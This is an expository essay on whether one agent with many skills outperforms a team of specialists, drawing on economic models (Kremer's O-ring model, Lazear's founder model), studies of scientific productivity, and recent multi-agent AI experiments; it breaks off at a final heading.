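# Combining many skills in one agent: returns beyond specialists and the costs of coordination

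## The argument and its terms

Some work needs several skills at once. One person with all of them can do it alone, or a team can divide it among specialists who each bring one skill. Economists, psychologists and people who study science and invention have compared these two arrangements, and researchers now make the same comparison with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The open question is whether an agent with all the skills could do more than the best team of specialists with the same resources, and if so, on what kind of work.

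*The Pareto Best and the Curse of Doom*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, is about projects that never happen because nobody has the right mix of fairly ordinary skills. One of its examples is a new card game, which takes four skills to produce: designing rules that people enjoy, drawing the cards, arranging the printing, and handling payments and stock. Would one person with all four skills make a better game than four specialists?

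The post has a toy model that helps a little. Everyone gets 100 points to spend on being good at things. Professional quality starts at around 50 points in an area, and the leading talents in a field spend about 75 on it. If the card game needs professional quality in all four areas, it needs 200 points, so four professionals can make it and no individual can. But the post is mostly about projects that need something like 10 points in each of four areas. Anybody could afford 40 points; hardly anybody has spent them in those four places. (The post itself calls the model incorrect, since real people do not all have the same total.)

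One person has an advantage because the four jobs affect each other. The number of cards changes the printing bill and so the price, and the length of the rules text decides how much room the artist has. Someone who knows all four jobs can weigh these things while designing. Four specialists have to realise that there is something to ask, and then ask each other. The post makes the same point about software. Business graduates misjudge which problems are easy for a programmer, and programmers misjudge what customers would pay for, so both can overlook a problem that they would easily solve together.

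A cheaper option is to buy the missing skill. Printing companies accept image files, image generators are good enough for a prototype, and payment firms sell a ready-made checkout, so a designer can now concentrate on the rules. The number of skills a project needs therefore depends partly on what can be bought.

### Definitions

A *skill* is an ability that someone can measure, and could in principle improve, separately from other abilities. This is a simplification. For example, *Being the (Pareto) Best in the World*, the 2019 LessWrong essay that the card-game post builds on, treats macroeconomic modelling as one skill but notes that it is really a bundle of several.

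A *specialist* is strong in one skill and ordinary or weak in the rest. An *integrated agent* is one agent that has many skills, shares memory across them, and can use them together on a problem. The shared memory matters because someone can have several skills without integrating them. For example, a person might know both statistics and gerontology (the study of ageing) but never think of one while working on the other.

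A *team of specialists* pools different skills by dividing the work. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, an economic model of firms from Google DeepMind, give a worked example. A coder has skill 9 in coding and 1 in writing, and a writer has the reverse. The model rates joint ability by the harmonic mean of the two skills,

L = 2 / (1/y₁ + 1/y₂),

which stays close to the lower of the two numbers. The coder alone scores 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and so does the writer. Put them together and their average skills are 5 and 5, which gives a score of 5 per head. Neither has learned anything, and each now counts for nearly three times as much.

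*Returns beyond specialists* are the extra value that an integrated agent produces over the best team of specialists with the same resources. Resources must be equal because a team of AI agents makes several calls to a language model where a single agent makes one, so a team may win only because it made more calls. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) therefore holds the total number of calls fixed, and the team's advantage disappears.

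The choice of measure also matters in the coder-and-writer example. An integrated agent with skill 5 in both tasks has the same score per head as the pair, but Imas and colleagues also multiply the score by a factor for firm size, because people who divide their work each get more done, until the burden of coordination offsets the gain. At the coordination level they assign to the coders and writers, this factor is about 2.0 for someone working alone and about 2.8 in a firm of six, the best size. A lone integrated agent who coordinates no better than the specialists would therefore need a skill of about 6.8 in both tasks to match the output per head of six of them. If it could work alongside copies of itself, 5 would be enough. Comparing one agent with a team is different from comparing a team of integrated agents with a team of specialists, and people who argue about this often switch between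 the two.

### The argument

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Some valuable outcomes are *joint requirements*: they fail, or lose most of their value, if any one of several skills is weak.
2. The skills are nearly independent, meaning that strength in one is a poor guide to strength in another, so few individuals have them all.
3. A team can supply the missing skills only at a *coordination cost*, which is the time, effort and lost information involved in dividing work and joining the results.
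4. One system could hold all the skills at a lower *integration cost*, which is what it pays in learning time, capacity, interference between skills and choosing the right skill for the moment.
5. Therefore such a system would exceed the best team of specialists on those outcomes.

Premise 1 is the easiest to grant, at least for some tasks. Theorists model it in different ways, for instance by multiplying the skill levels or by letting the weakest one set the result. *On the Cost of Evolving Task Specialization in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) reports a small experiment in which "dropper" robots bring objects to a cache and "collector" robots carry them on to a nest, while generalist robots do the whole job. A fast dropper is useless if the collector leaves the objects in the cache, and the generalists outscored every group of specialists. Two collectors had performed equally well during training,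 but one was in the best specialist group and the other in the worst, because the first covered the cache evenly and the second circled at one side of it.

The conclusion does not strictly need premise 2. If a system could hold all the skills using fewer resources than a team needs to coordinate them, it would beat the team however rare the combination was among people. Premise 2 explains why most projects rely on teams in the first place. Suppose that one person in ten is good enough at each of the card game's four skills. If the skills are independent, only one person in ten thousand has all four, so most projects have to use a team. If the skills always occur together, one person in ten has all four, and a project could probably find a single person to do the work.

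Premises 3 and 4 compare costs but leave out anything a team gains from being several minds. The conclusion, statement 5, therefore also depends on the unstated assumption that these gains are small or that the integrated system can reproduce them.

### Where the objections fall

Some critics attack premise 2 on the grounds that skills are correlated. Psychologists have long found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The more this holds for the skills a project needs, the less rare it is for one person to have them all. This would probably shrink the advantage of an integrated system, which would compete with able all-rounders as well as teams.

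Premise 3 is probably true of human teams but much less certain for AI teams. Imas and colleagues attribute coordination costs in human teams to limited attention and memory, knowledge that people cannot fully put into words, and each member's private interests. Copies of one AI model share the same parameters and can hand over their complete working state, so they need not have these problems. Imas and colleagues leave open whether they do. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, are more confident that AI agents have fewer coordination costs than people do. If they are right, a team of agents, rather than a single agent, may be the easiest way to combine many skills in one piece of AI work.

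Premise 4 is the easiest of the four to challenge. Holding many skills has drawbacks, and an agent with many tools can lose to one with fewer. *Economy of Minds* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents bid for the right to carry out steps of financial research. The experimenters added a generalist with all four available tools to see whether it would take over. It did not, and specialists kept winning many of the auctions. The paper attributes this to the limited length of the prompt, which holds an agent's instructions. The generalist's prompt had to cover tool formats, accounting checks, date coverage and much else, while a specialist could tune its whole prompt to one narrow subproblem. Krier (2025) argues more generally, in notes that the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted, that the "single genius model" of AI overlooks how costly computation is and how little text a model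 can attend to at once. These limits depend on budgets for computation and text, which grow over time. A generalist with a prompt four times as long might have done better in that market, although a fair comparison would then have to give the specialists longer prompts too.

Singer and Garzino Demo argue mainly against the hidden assumption. They say a varied group searches more of the possible answers than any single inquirer, is slower to settle on a wrong one, and can let some members be careful while others speculate. Their best example is the peptic ulcer. Early studies favoured excess stomach acid as the cause, and an influential one seemed to rule out bacteria, but a few researchers kept working on the bacterial hypothesis and turned out to be right. A single inquirer with the same early evidence would probably have dropped it. This is a serious point about research, where nobody knows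 in advance which approach will work, but it has less force for joint requirements. Getting a card game printed and sold is not a search among rival hypotheses, and members of a group can approach a problem differently even if they all have the same skills.

Coordination costs, which favour one agent over a team, return when an agent divides its own work. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, describe how an AI agent with a complex task can now start copies of itself, give each a subtask and recombine the results. They see this as a strength, and it may be, but someone has to write the subtasks and fit the pieces together. *The Specification Gap* (2026) tested coding agents that split a job between them and found that they scored 25 to 30 percentage points below a single agent, even with full specifications. Part of that gap arose because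 the single agent could see some code that the split agents had to guess at, but in a separate test, coordination accounted for the larger part. For this reason, an integrated agent is defined by shared memory rather than shared origin, and copies that know only what they write to each other count as a team.

### Rare, valuable, and better than a team

People who praise someone with many skills tend to conflate three claims: that the combination is rare, that it is valuable, and that one agent who has it outperforms a team.

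Rare combinations of skills are easy to find. *Being the (Pareto) Best in the World* estimates that a hundred specialties give about ten thousand pairs and a million triples. The essay recommends aiming for the *Pareto frontier*, the set of people whom nobody beats in one skill without being worse in another. There is only one best table tennis player, but any number of people can be on the frontier of table tennis and sprinting. Few of them will earn anything by it, because hardly any problem calls for both skills. The essay uses the term "problem density" for how common such problems are, and its more promising examples are statistics with gerontology and cryptography with monetary economics.

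A combination of skills can also be rare and valuable without one person needing to have them all. The card-game post mentions the usual software startup, where one founder understands the technology and another understands pricing and selling. Few people are very good at both, and the combination is worth a great deal, but two founders can supply it together. The value of the combination then goes to specialists, as in Imas and colleagues' model economy, where a coder's pay rises from 1.49 to 4.13 once there are writers to work with.

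The claim that one agent is better than a team is the hardest of the three to support. In the same model, an agent with skill 3 in both coding and writing would score 3. That beats every individual in the economy, where coders and writers have the highest score, 1.8, but it loses to any coder and writer who team up. Comparing individuals therefore cannot settle the matter, and success stories don't help much either. According to the card-game post, Andy Weir's novel *The Martian* works only because he had put effort into both writing and space exploration. That may be true, but a good novelist working with an engineer might have managed it too, and nobody has tested this.

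The argument can therefore hold for some tasks and fail for others, and simulations suggest that which tasks it holds for can depend on things other than the skills. Meluso, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks*, ran groups of simple problem-solving programs on 30 mathematical tasks. They define a generalist as an agent that can interpret many other agents' actions, and a specialist as one that can interpret few. The study compares groups with each other and doesn't test a lone agent. Groups of generalists did better where the difficulty lay in finding new solutions, choosing among them or coordinating decisions. Where agents had competing objectives, specialists with a few generalists to mediate did better. The results also depended on how much each agent could search per step. With a wide search, the pure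 specialists finished 6.7% ahead of the pure generalists, and with a very narrow one the generalists finished 7.3% ahead. The reason is that every colleague an agent can interpret adds variables to its own problem. The extra information helps an agent choose a direction when it can take only small steps, but an agent that searches widely can get lost in the far larger space that the extra variables create.

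## How outcomes depend on several skills

A task is a joint requirement, in the sense of premise 1, only if the skills it requires combine in a certain way. For example, a lopsided agent might score (9, 9, 1) out of ten on three skills, and an all-rounder (6, 6, 6). There are four simple ways to combine three scores into one, and which agent is better depends on the method used.

| Form | Rule | Lopsided agent (9, 9, 1) | All-rounder (6, 6, 6) |
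|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | add the skills | 19 | 18 |
| Product | multiply the skills | 81 | 216 |
| Minimum | take the lowest skill | 1 | 6 |
| Maximum | take the highest skill | 9 | 6 |

The lopsided agent scores higher when skills are combined by taking their sum or maximum, and the all-rounder scores higher when they are combined by taking their product or minimum. Only the product (the *multiplicative model*) and the minimum (the *weakest-link model*) describe tasks that require all the skills together, because an agent can make up for a weak skill under the sum and ignore it under the maximum.

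The forms also differ in which skill is most worth improving. Raising the lopsided agent's weak skill from 1 to 2 adds 1 to the sum, doubles the product to 162 and the minimum to 2, and leaves the maximum at 9. Raising one of its 9s to 10 also adds 1 to the sum, but it only increases the product from 81 to 90 and leaves the minimum at 1.

The distinction between sums and products is less sharp than it appears in the table. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the same work can look additive on one scale and multiplicative on another. Probabilities are a better basis for a model than scores such as 6 out of 10, which have no natural scale.

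### The O-ring model

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) presents the best-known product model. The name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one of them, the O-ring seals, malfunctioned at the launch temperature.

In the model, a firm makes something in n tasks, with one worker on each. A worker's skill, q, is the share of the product's full value that survives on average when that worker does the task. A q of 0.95 can mean that the worker does the task perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise ruins the product, or that the worker always does it slightly badly, so that the product keeps 95% of its value. Expected output is

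E(y) = k^α · (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) · nB,

where k is capital, α is how strongly output responds to capital, and B is output per worker, with one unit of capital, when nobody makes a mistake. A firm cannot make up for low quality with quantity, so two mediocre chefs don't replace one good one.

Small differences in skill have a large effect on output when every task must go right. If a product needs ten tasks and each goes right 90% of the time, all ten go right about 35% of the time (0.90¹⁰). If each goes right 95% of the time, all ten go right about 60% of the time. An improvement of less than 6% in each task therefore raises output by more than 70%. One weak task can cancel this gain. With nine tasks at 95% and one at 50%, all ten go right about 32% of the time, which is worse than with ten tasks at 90%.

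Poor performance at one task also lowers the value of skill at the others. In Kremer's example, everyone in an economy becomes half as good at two tasks, say machine maintenance and accounting. Output falls by 75%, and so does the reward for being better at any other task, because three quarters of the value that a careful worker would have protected is now lost anyway. Workers in those other tasks then have less reason to train, which lowers output further.

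Because skills multiply, strong workers also end up with strong colleagues. Suppose two firms each need two workers, and the four available have skills of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. If each firm hires one strong and one weak worker, each product keeps 0.45 of its value, for a total of 0.90. If one firm hires both strong workers and the other hires both weak ones, the products keep 0.81 and 0.25, for a total of 1.06. Bidding leads to the second arrangement. A firm that already has a 0.9 worker gains 0.36 by replacing a weak colleague with a strong one, while a firm with a 0.5 worker gains only 0.20, so the first firm offers more.

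Kremer supports the model with several familiar facts that fit it. For example, secretaries at investment banks earn more than those at retail banks, as they should if the best bankers work with the best secretaries. He grants that each of these facts could have other causes. They are also weak evidence for the product form in particular, because he derives the same matching from other formulas in which one worker's skill raises the value of another's.

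### The product form and teams

The n in Kremer's formula is the number of tasks, which can differ from the number of workers. Kremer sees no reason to think mistakes become more likely if one worker puts on the bolt and another puts on the nut. So a team can also meet a joint requirement, and the formula's product form alone doesn't give a single agent an advantage.

If anything, multiplying skill scores favours the team, which can put its best member on each task. Three specialists who each have a 9 in a different skill and a 1 in the other two can together achieve a product of 729, compared with 216 for an all-rounder with a 6 in each skill. They can do this with the same hours of work. If every task takes the same time, three all-rounders who each do all three tasks finish as many projects as three specialists who do one task each. An integrated agent with a 9 in every skill would only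 match the team, and would get ahead only if the team lost some output to coordination. If the specialists lost 30% of their output this way, an integrated agent would need about an 8 in each skill to match them.

Kremer assumes that different workers make mistakes independently, which may hide an advantage of having one agent do every task. One agent's mistakes might cluster, for instance because it misread the whole assignment. When a product needs every task done right, clustering helps, because a product with three fatal mistakes is no worse than a product with one. In the extreme case, an agent with a success rate of 0.95 gets either all ten tasks right or all ten wrong, so it delivers a good product 95% of the time, compared with 60% for ten equally reliable specialists whose mistakes are independent. Real agents presumably fall well short of this.

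Teams have their own advantage when one worker can back up another. Kremer mentions an aircraft with a second pilot, who takes over if the first fails. With pilots of skill 0.9 and 0.5, at least one succeeds 95% of the time (1 − 0.1 × 0.5). Mixing strong and weak pilots raises the average success rate in this case. Two mixed crews would each succeed 95% of the time, while pairing strong with strong and weak with weak would give success rates of 99% and 75%, an average of 87%.

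Kremer also looks at work done in stages, where workers can discard a spoiled piece before putting more effort into it. One of Rembrandt's assistants would prepare the canvas and another would paint most of a figure. If the result was acceptable, Rembrandt painted the face and hands. The best worker belongs at the end, where a mistake destroys the most value. Rembrandt could surely have prepared his own canvases, so the team's leader had all the skills, but dividing the work still made sense because his time was better spent on faces and hands.

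### Founders and specialists

In *Entrepreneurship*, Lazear (2003) built a model to explain why founders tend to be jacks-of-all-trades. People in the model have two skills, x₁ and x₂. Employees can specialise, so they earn according to their better skill, max(x₁, x₂). Founders need both skills and earn λ · min(x₁, x₂), where λ is what the market pays for entrepreneurial talent. People start a company if λ times their weaker skill is more than their stronger skill.

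Lazear gives the example of two students who each scored 1200 on the SAT, an American university entrance test. One has 800 in mathematics and 400 in the verbal part, and the other has 600 in each. If λ is 1.5, the lopsided student would earn 800 as a specialist and 600 as a founder, while the balanced student would earn 600 as a specialist and 900 as a founder. The lopsided student would start a company only if λ rose above 2.

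The market sets λ. When few people have balanced skills, founders are scarce, and λ rises until enough people want to become founders. Lazear also proves that, for any given λ, the supply of founders falls with each additional independent skill a business needs. In his simulation with two independent, normally distributed skills and λ at 3, 14% of people become founders, and they earn on average about four times as much as the specialists.

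Founders in Lazear's model still hire specialists, and they need several skills because they have to judge whom to hire. If the model is right, a company needs somebody who understands all of its parts reasonably well. That is a much weaker claim than saying one agent should do all the work.

To test the model, Lazear used a survey of about 5,000 graduates of Stanford's business school. The more roles people had held, the more often their next job was at a company they had helped found. The share was 3% for people with fewer than three earlier roles, 10% for three to sixteen, and 29% for more than sixteen. People who have held many roles have usually worked longer, but the link remained when Lazear controlled for age and year of graduation. With these controls, each extra role was associated with an increase of about one percentage point in the share, which averaged 6.6%.

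Lazear's other results are less convincing. Founders had taken a slightly more varied set of courses as students, which he calls weak support. The model also implies that a founder's income depends on their weakest skill, so balanced founders should earn more than lopsided ones with the same total skill. Lazear comes closest to testing this minimum form directly in a sample of 234, where neither the spread of founders' courses nor the spread of their grades predicted their highest income. The sample is small and business-school grades are a crude measure of skill, so this doesn't refute the model.

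Silva (2006), in *The Jack-of-All-Trades Entrepreneur*, doubts that acquiring more skills makes people become entrepreneurs. In an Italian survey of work histories, he first found the same pattern as Lazear, with one more role associated with a 2.5 percentage point higher chance of being an entrepreneur. The association disappeared when he compared each person only with themselves over time, which removes the influence of any trait that stays constant. Silva concludes that if being a jack-of-all-trades matters, it matters as an innate ability.

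This is a problem for anyone who hopes to become a founder by changing jobs often, but less so for Lazear's model, which also works if people are born with balanced skills. Silva's test is also limited because he counts self-employed people without employees as entrepreneurs. Lazear excludes them because a handyman who works alone needs fewer business skills. And the average person in Silva's data had held fewer than two roles, so there was little change within each career to study.

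*Does skill balancing prepare for entrepreneurship?* (2022) raises the more basic objection that earlier studies had neglected whether balanced skills help anyone run a company. People who already want to start one may collect varied experience on the way. If so, the number of founders reflects their plans and is very little evidence of how skills combine.

### Adding or multiplying

A more direct test of whether two factors multiply rather than add is to check whether each matters more when the other is high. Psychologists have long applied this idea to work, describing performance as ability times motivation. Motivation is not a skill as defined here, but the logic is the same and there is far more data.

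Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Interactive, Additive, and Relative Effects of Cognitive Ability*, collected raw data or new calculations from the researchers behind earlier studies. Their main test covered 40 samples with 8,507 people. Performance predicted from ability plus motivation had a correlation of 0.56 with actual performance, and adding the product of the two to the formula raised the correlation to 0.58. Ability accounted for 60.1% of the variation that the full formula explained, motivation for 30.5% and the product for 9.4%. The product's share was 17.0% for performance in real jobs and 2.3% for laboratory tasks.

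They also found that a rise of one standard deviation in ability went with a rise in performance of 0.22 standard deviations among people with low motivation, 0.24 at average motivation and 0.25 at high motivation. Across 67 separate analyses, the effect of ability grew clearly with motivation in 23, shrank clearly in 17 and hardly changed in 27.

Vancouver, Carlson, Dhanani and Colton objected in 2021 that this method is unfair to the product. A sum and a product can often explain the same variation, and the method attributes all of it to the sum. Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues replied in *Assessing and Interpreting Interaction Effects* (2021) that the method is standard and correct. They also ran their critics' preferred test on 69 data sets, and the product term was not statistically significant in 90% of the analyses. Single samples are often too small to detect an effect of this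 kind, so the nearly flat slopes in the pooled data are better evidence.

Those slopes are still consistent with a product, because a product looks much like a sum when nobody scores very low. For example, if output is exactly ability times motivation and everyone scores between 8 and 10 on both, two 8s give 64, and raising either one to 10 gives 80. If the two gains of 16 simply added, two 10s would give 96 instead of the actual 100, a difference that a researcher with noisy data would probably miss. If scores can fall to 0, a sum fails completely, because a 10 and a 0 give an output of 0.

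Van Iddekinge and colleagues accept that the product form would hold for someone with no ability or no motivation, but they reply that workplaces contain no such people because firms don't hire them, or they quit or get fired. Leaving these cases out is fair for a theory of job performance, but they matter a great deal in comparisons with specialists, because a specialist may have almost none of a skill that a project needs. Adding up skills is probably good enough for ranking people who are all competent at everything, but it would be a bad way to judge whether a novelist who cannot program should build a payment system alone.

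The spread of results between people also gives some evidence of whether abilities multiply or add. *How much do people differ in productivity?*, an informal research review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that if output is a product of many abilities, a few people should produce a very large share of it, whereas people should differ much less if output is a sum. The physicist William Shockley used the product model to explain differences in scientists' publication counts. In many regular jobs, the top 10% produce only about a quarter of the total, which looks more like a sum. But in a sample of founders from Y Combinator, an investor in startups, about 1% held 80% of the equity. Luck and popularity that feeds on itself can also produce skewed results, so a skewed distribution does not prove that abilities multiply.

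### When the best skill is enough

Premise 1 may be false for some kinds of work. The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *AI research is a max-performance domain* that people in his field can be world-class while being very good at only one part of the job. He has seen researchers change the field who were terrible at presenting and had no political sense, and he knows a top researcher who would probably fail a basic coding interview. He says consistency doesn't matter much either, because someone can have dozens of failed projects and still succeed with one seminal work every few years. He contrasts this with a football defender, who can lose a match with a single mistake, and a pianist, who has to master every part of a concerto.

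Wei offers personal observation but no data, and he has mostly noticed people who succeeded. Researchers who failed because they couldn't present their work or write code are harder to notice. He also combines the claim that the best skill outweighs the others with the claim that the best few projects outweigh the rest. The claim about projects is easier to believe, and it could be true even if each project requires several skills together.

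The economist Charles Jones models whole economies with this structure in *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*. Inputs to production complement each other, so a problem at any point in the chain can cut output substantially. Consumers, however, switch easily between finished goods, so the most productive parts of the economy account for a disproportionate share of total output. Research could work the same way. A new AI model needs data, code and computing infrastructure that all work, but a career needs only a few such successes. Wei's researcher who would fail the coding interview can still achieve them if a colleague writes the code.

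## Why strong combinations of skills are rare

A combination of skills is rarer when it includes more skills or when fewer people are good enough at each one. If the skills are independent, as premise 2 assumes, and a share p of people are good enough at each of n skills, then the share who are good enough at all of them is pⁿ. In the card game, 1 in 10 people are good enough at each of four skills, so 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, are good enough at all four. The combination would be less rare if the skills were positively correlated.

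| Share who meet each standard | Two skills | Four skills | Eight skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 1 in 4 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 256 |
| One in ten | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| One in fifty | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 6.25 million | 1 in 39 trillion |

Few people meet the standard in many skills at once, even when each standard is low. Half of all people are above the median in any one skill, but if eight skills are independent, only 1 person in 256 is above the median in all eight. For half of all people to meet eight such standards, each standard could exclude only the weakest 8%.

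One in 10,000 still means 800,000 people worldwide, but a company with 500 employees has only a 5% chance of employing one. Someone interviewing people at random would need to see an average of 10,000 to find one person with all four skills, but only about 20 to assemble a team that has them all. If only one person in fifty has each skill, those averages rise to 6.25 million and 104. A team can therefore lose a lot to coordination and still be the only practical option.

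In *The number of exceptional people*, Gignac simulated a population with intelligence, conscientiousness and emotional stability, which he takes to be the main traits that matter in recruitment, and allowed for the correlations between them. Fewer than 85 people in a million were at least two standard deviations above average in all three, or in roughly the top 2% for each. At three standard deviations, it was one person in 20 million, according to ZME Science. The same calculation works for skills as for these traits.

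### Shockley's hurdles

Shockley presented his product model of publication counts in a 1957 study of papers and patents from large government, industry and university laboratories. *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (Zener, 1968) reproduces the figures for Los Alamos, where 161 men published a total of 258 papers in four years. More than a third of the men published nothing, and a very small group wrote much of the total.

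Shockley suggested that a researcher has to clear a series of hurdles to publish a paper. An ecologist's blog post, *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*, gives his list, which is roughly as follows:

1. think of a good problem
2. work on it
3. recognise a worthwhile result
4. decide when to stop and write it up
5. write adequately
6. learn from criticism
7. submit the paper to a journal
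8. persist with any changes the journal wants.

If a researcher must clear eight hurdles to publish, with probabilities p₁ to p₈, their rate of publication is proportional to p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈. Someone 50% better than average at every hurdle then publishes about 26 times (1.5⁸) as much as someone average at all of them. A researcher with good ideas who almost never submits a paper still publishes almost nothing.

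The factor of 26 depends on the number of hurdles, and Shockley could have drawn up the list differently. A reader of the blog post pointed out that "work on it" contains several hurdles, such as getting money, setting up experiments and analysing data. With twelve hurdles, the same 50% advantage at each would give a factor of 130.

Different people can clear different hurdles, as with the tasks in Kremer's model. Another reader suggested that researchers could use the list to choose collaborators, so that someone bad at writing up results looks for someone good at it.

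### Why products give skewed results

When output is the product of many independent factors, its logarithm is the sum of many independent terms. If no term dominates, this sum is approximately normal by the central limit theorem, so output approximately follows a *lognormal* distribution. Most people then produce relatively little, and a few produce far more.

For example, suppose there are eight factors, and the logarithm of each has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. A person who just makes the top 1% in one factor has 3.2 times the median. Output is the product of the factors, so its logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √8, or 1.41. A person who just makes the top 1% in output therefore produces 27 times the median, and this multiple grows with the number of factors.

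In the same example, someone with 1.5 times the median in one factor is at about the 79th percentile, but only about four people in a million would be that good in all eight, like Shockley's researcher. Yet about one person in ninety would match this researcher's output, because when factors multiply, a very high one can make up for a somewhat low one. The extreme rarities in the table above therefore apply to projects with a strict minimum in every skill. If skills multiply, people with excellent results are much easier to find than people who are strong in everything.

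### How many factors?

Zener tried to work out the number of factors from the shape of the distribution. He assumed that each factor is equally likely to take any value from zero to some maximum. Each factor then averages half its maximum, so the average product of n factors is 1/2ⁿ of the largest possible product. His model approaches the lognormal distribution only when n is large.

A model with three factors fitted the Los Alamos data closely. The average there was 1.6 papers, so the model's maximum is 8 × 1.6, or about 13. The model also implies that 37% of the men would produce less than half a paper in four years, which agrees well with the third or more who published nothing. Output becomes much more concentrated as the number of factors rises. Under Zener's assumptions, the top 10% of people produce 19% of the total when there is one factor, 38% when there are three and 71% when there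 are eight.

The fit doesn't show what the factors are. Zener proposed curiosity, ability to learn and intellectual vigour, and he was "especially pleased" with the number three because he had told students for years that research requires these three qualities.

In *Statistical Theories of Success* (1970), Zener studied larger groups, including 6,891 chemistry authors whose surnames began with A or B. They had published an average of 2.3 papers beyond their first, and the most prolific had published 345, about 149 times the average. Zener therefore estimated eight factors, since 8 is the smallest n for which 2ⁿ exceeds 149. Although the estimate starts from a single author, the resulting curve fitted the whole sample well. For 1,539 clinical chemists, Zener needed seven factors.

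He explained the larger numbers by adding factors other than personal ability. The clinical chemists' four extra factors might be time for research, facilities, technical help and stimulating colleagues. The eighth factor in the largest sample might be how closely an author's interests matched the fields the index covered. If so, most of the factors in these two groups are not skills, and a person who acquired every relevant skill would still lack several things that make researchers productive.

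Zener also imagined a task that needs 20 basic mental abilities. He estimated that someone in the top half for all 20 would be 2,800 times as successful as the average person. He put the frequency of such people at one in 2,000,000, although if the abilities were independent it would be one in 2²⁰, or about one in 1.05 million.

In 1999, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed that talent for a field comes from several inherited traits multiplied together, with some counting for more than others. In this model, a person who completely lacks one of the traits has no talent for that field. A child would have to inherit the whole set, which could explain why very talented people often have children without the same talent.

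### Success that leads to more success

*Cumulative advantage*, in which success leads to more success, can skew results even when people differ very little in skill. A researcher who publishes a good first paper may get a lighter teaching load, better equipment and more productive collaborators, and so publish more.

Luck that compounds over years can follow the same mathematics as Shockley's, with years instead of skills as the factors that multiply. Suppose everybody starts equal, and each year a person's output either rises by half or falls by a third, with equal probability. After eight years, one person in 256 has had eight good years and produces 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much as at the start. Anyone who saw only the final distribution could mistake a run of luck for a rare combination of abilities.

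Aguinis, O'Boyle and colleagues (2016), in *Cumulative Advantage*, tested whether individual output is more skewed in the kinds of work where advantages should accumulate. They gathered 267 data sets and dropped those with unsuitable categories or too few observations. The remaining 229 contained 633,876 observations from research, entertainment, politics, sport, sales, manufacturing and other fields. The researchers compared the shapes of the distributions, so each case in their analysis was a data set rather than a worker.

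They expected four features to make output more skewed:

- past output makes further output cheaper, as when a travel agent gets repeat bookings
- a few people can take resources from the rest, as when the best players get most of the playing time
- workers have more freedom in how they do the job
- the job is more complex.

They expected a low ceiling on output to have the opposite effect.

All five features were associated as expected with the likelihood of a *power law*, a distribution in which extreme results are even more common than in a lognormal one. The first three were also associated with a larger share of stars, and a low ceiling with a smaller share. Aguinis and colleagues do not list complexity among the features associated with more stars. This is weak evidence against the multiplicative explanation, because complexity is the feature closest to the number of skills a job needs.

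The distribution of performance can depend heavily on the measure. Among 219 call-centre employees, calls per hour had a roughly normal distribution, while revenue per hour had a much heavier tail, even though the workers and their skills were the same. There is a limit to how many calls anyone can make in an hour, but a $1,000 sale may take no longer than a $100 sale.

The study is good evidence that working conditions affect the shape of the distribution, but it doesn't rule out the explanation that skills multiply together. It compares kinds of work rather than following people as their advantages build up. Freedom in a job might also let people use more of their skills, in which case Shockley's model would predict the same association.

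The exact shape of the tail could help in principle. Zener compared his model with a random-growth model by Herbert Simon, in which authors gain new papers in proportion to the number they already have. Simon's model predicted too many extremely productive chemists, and Zener's fitted better. But the better fit rules out only one version of cumulative advantage, because others, like the eight-year example above, produce a lognormal distribution. *Leaky Pipelines*, a set of notes on multi-step processes, adds that researchers who find power laws don't always check whether a lognormal would fit better.

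To settle the question, researchers would need to measure each skill separately and test whether the product of the measurements predicts output. The little evidence available seems to count against the hurdle model. In *Research Productivity and Publication Output*, Schwartz compared library science with other fields and concluded that intellectual traits were not useful for explaining differences in scholarly output. He concluded the same about education, institutional support and available time, which also counts against some of Zener's factors.

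### Room on the Pareto frontier

A rare combination of skills can be an advantage to the person who has it. John Wentworth's *Being the (Pareto) Best in the World* starts from the idea that easy opportunities for money or status don't last, because other people take them first. One way around this is to be the best in the world at something. Wentworth argues that it is much easier to be the best at a combination of skills, such as proteomics (the large-scale study of proteins) and macroeconomic modelling.

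He argues that these opportunities are still open because there are too many combinations for others to have taken them all. His figures of ten thousand pairs and a million triples count the same specialties in different orders as separate combinations. Without repeats, there are 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples, and about 10³⁰ combinations of all sizes, so the correction makes little difference to his argument.

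Being on the frontier is worth little if other people are close by. Suppose one person has skills of (7, 7) and the nearest rivals have (6, 9) and (9, 6). Only the first person can solve problems that need between 6 and 7 in both skills. If the rivals have (6.9, 7.1) and (7.1, 6.9) instead, that range narrows to between 6.9 and 7 in both, which leaves a hundredth of the area. Wentworth calls this area "elbow room".

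The frontier is also harder to reach than it may seem. If we rank everyone by their first skill, the person in place k is on the frontier only when they have the highest second skill among the top k. If the skills are independent, the chance of that is 1/k. Adding 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on for eight billion people gives about 23, so only about 23 people would be on the frontier for two skills that everybody practises. With three skills, there would be about 270. Wentworth's strategy works best when hardly anybody has tried both skills, as is surely true of proteomics and macroeconomics. An economist who wanted to combine them would have to start as a beginner in biology and might not find a useful problem.

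Useful problems also attract competitors. If statistics proves valuable in gerontology, universities will teach gerontologists more of it and journals will expect it. The combination may become an ordinary qualification after some years, so people gain most if they acquire it early or have skills that others find hard to learn.

Wentworth's evidence that people exploit such frontiers is that academics find productive research areas by working with someone from another department. He gives no data, and the example describes two specialists working together rather than one person with both skills.

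### The six-skill calculation

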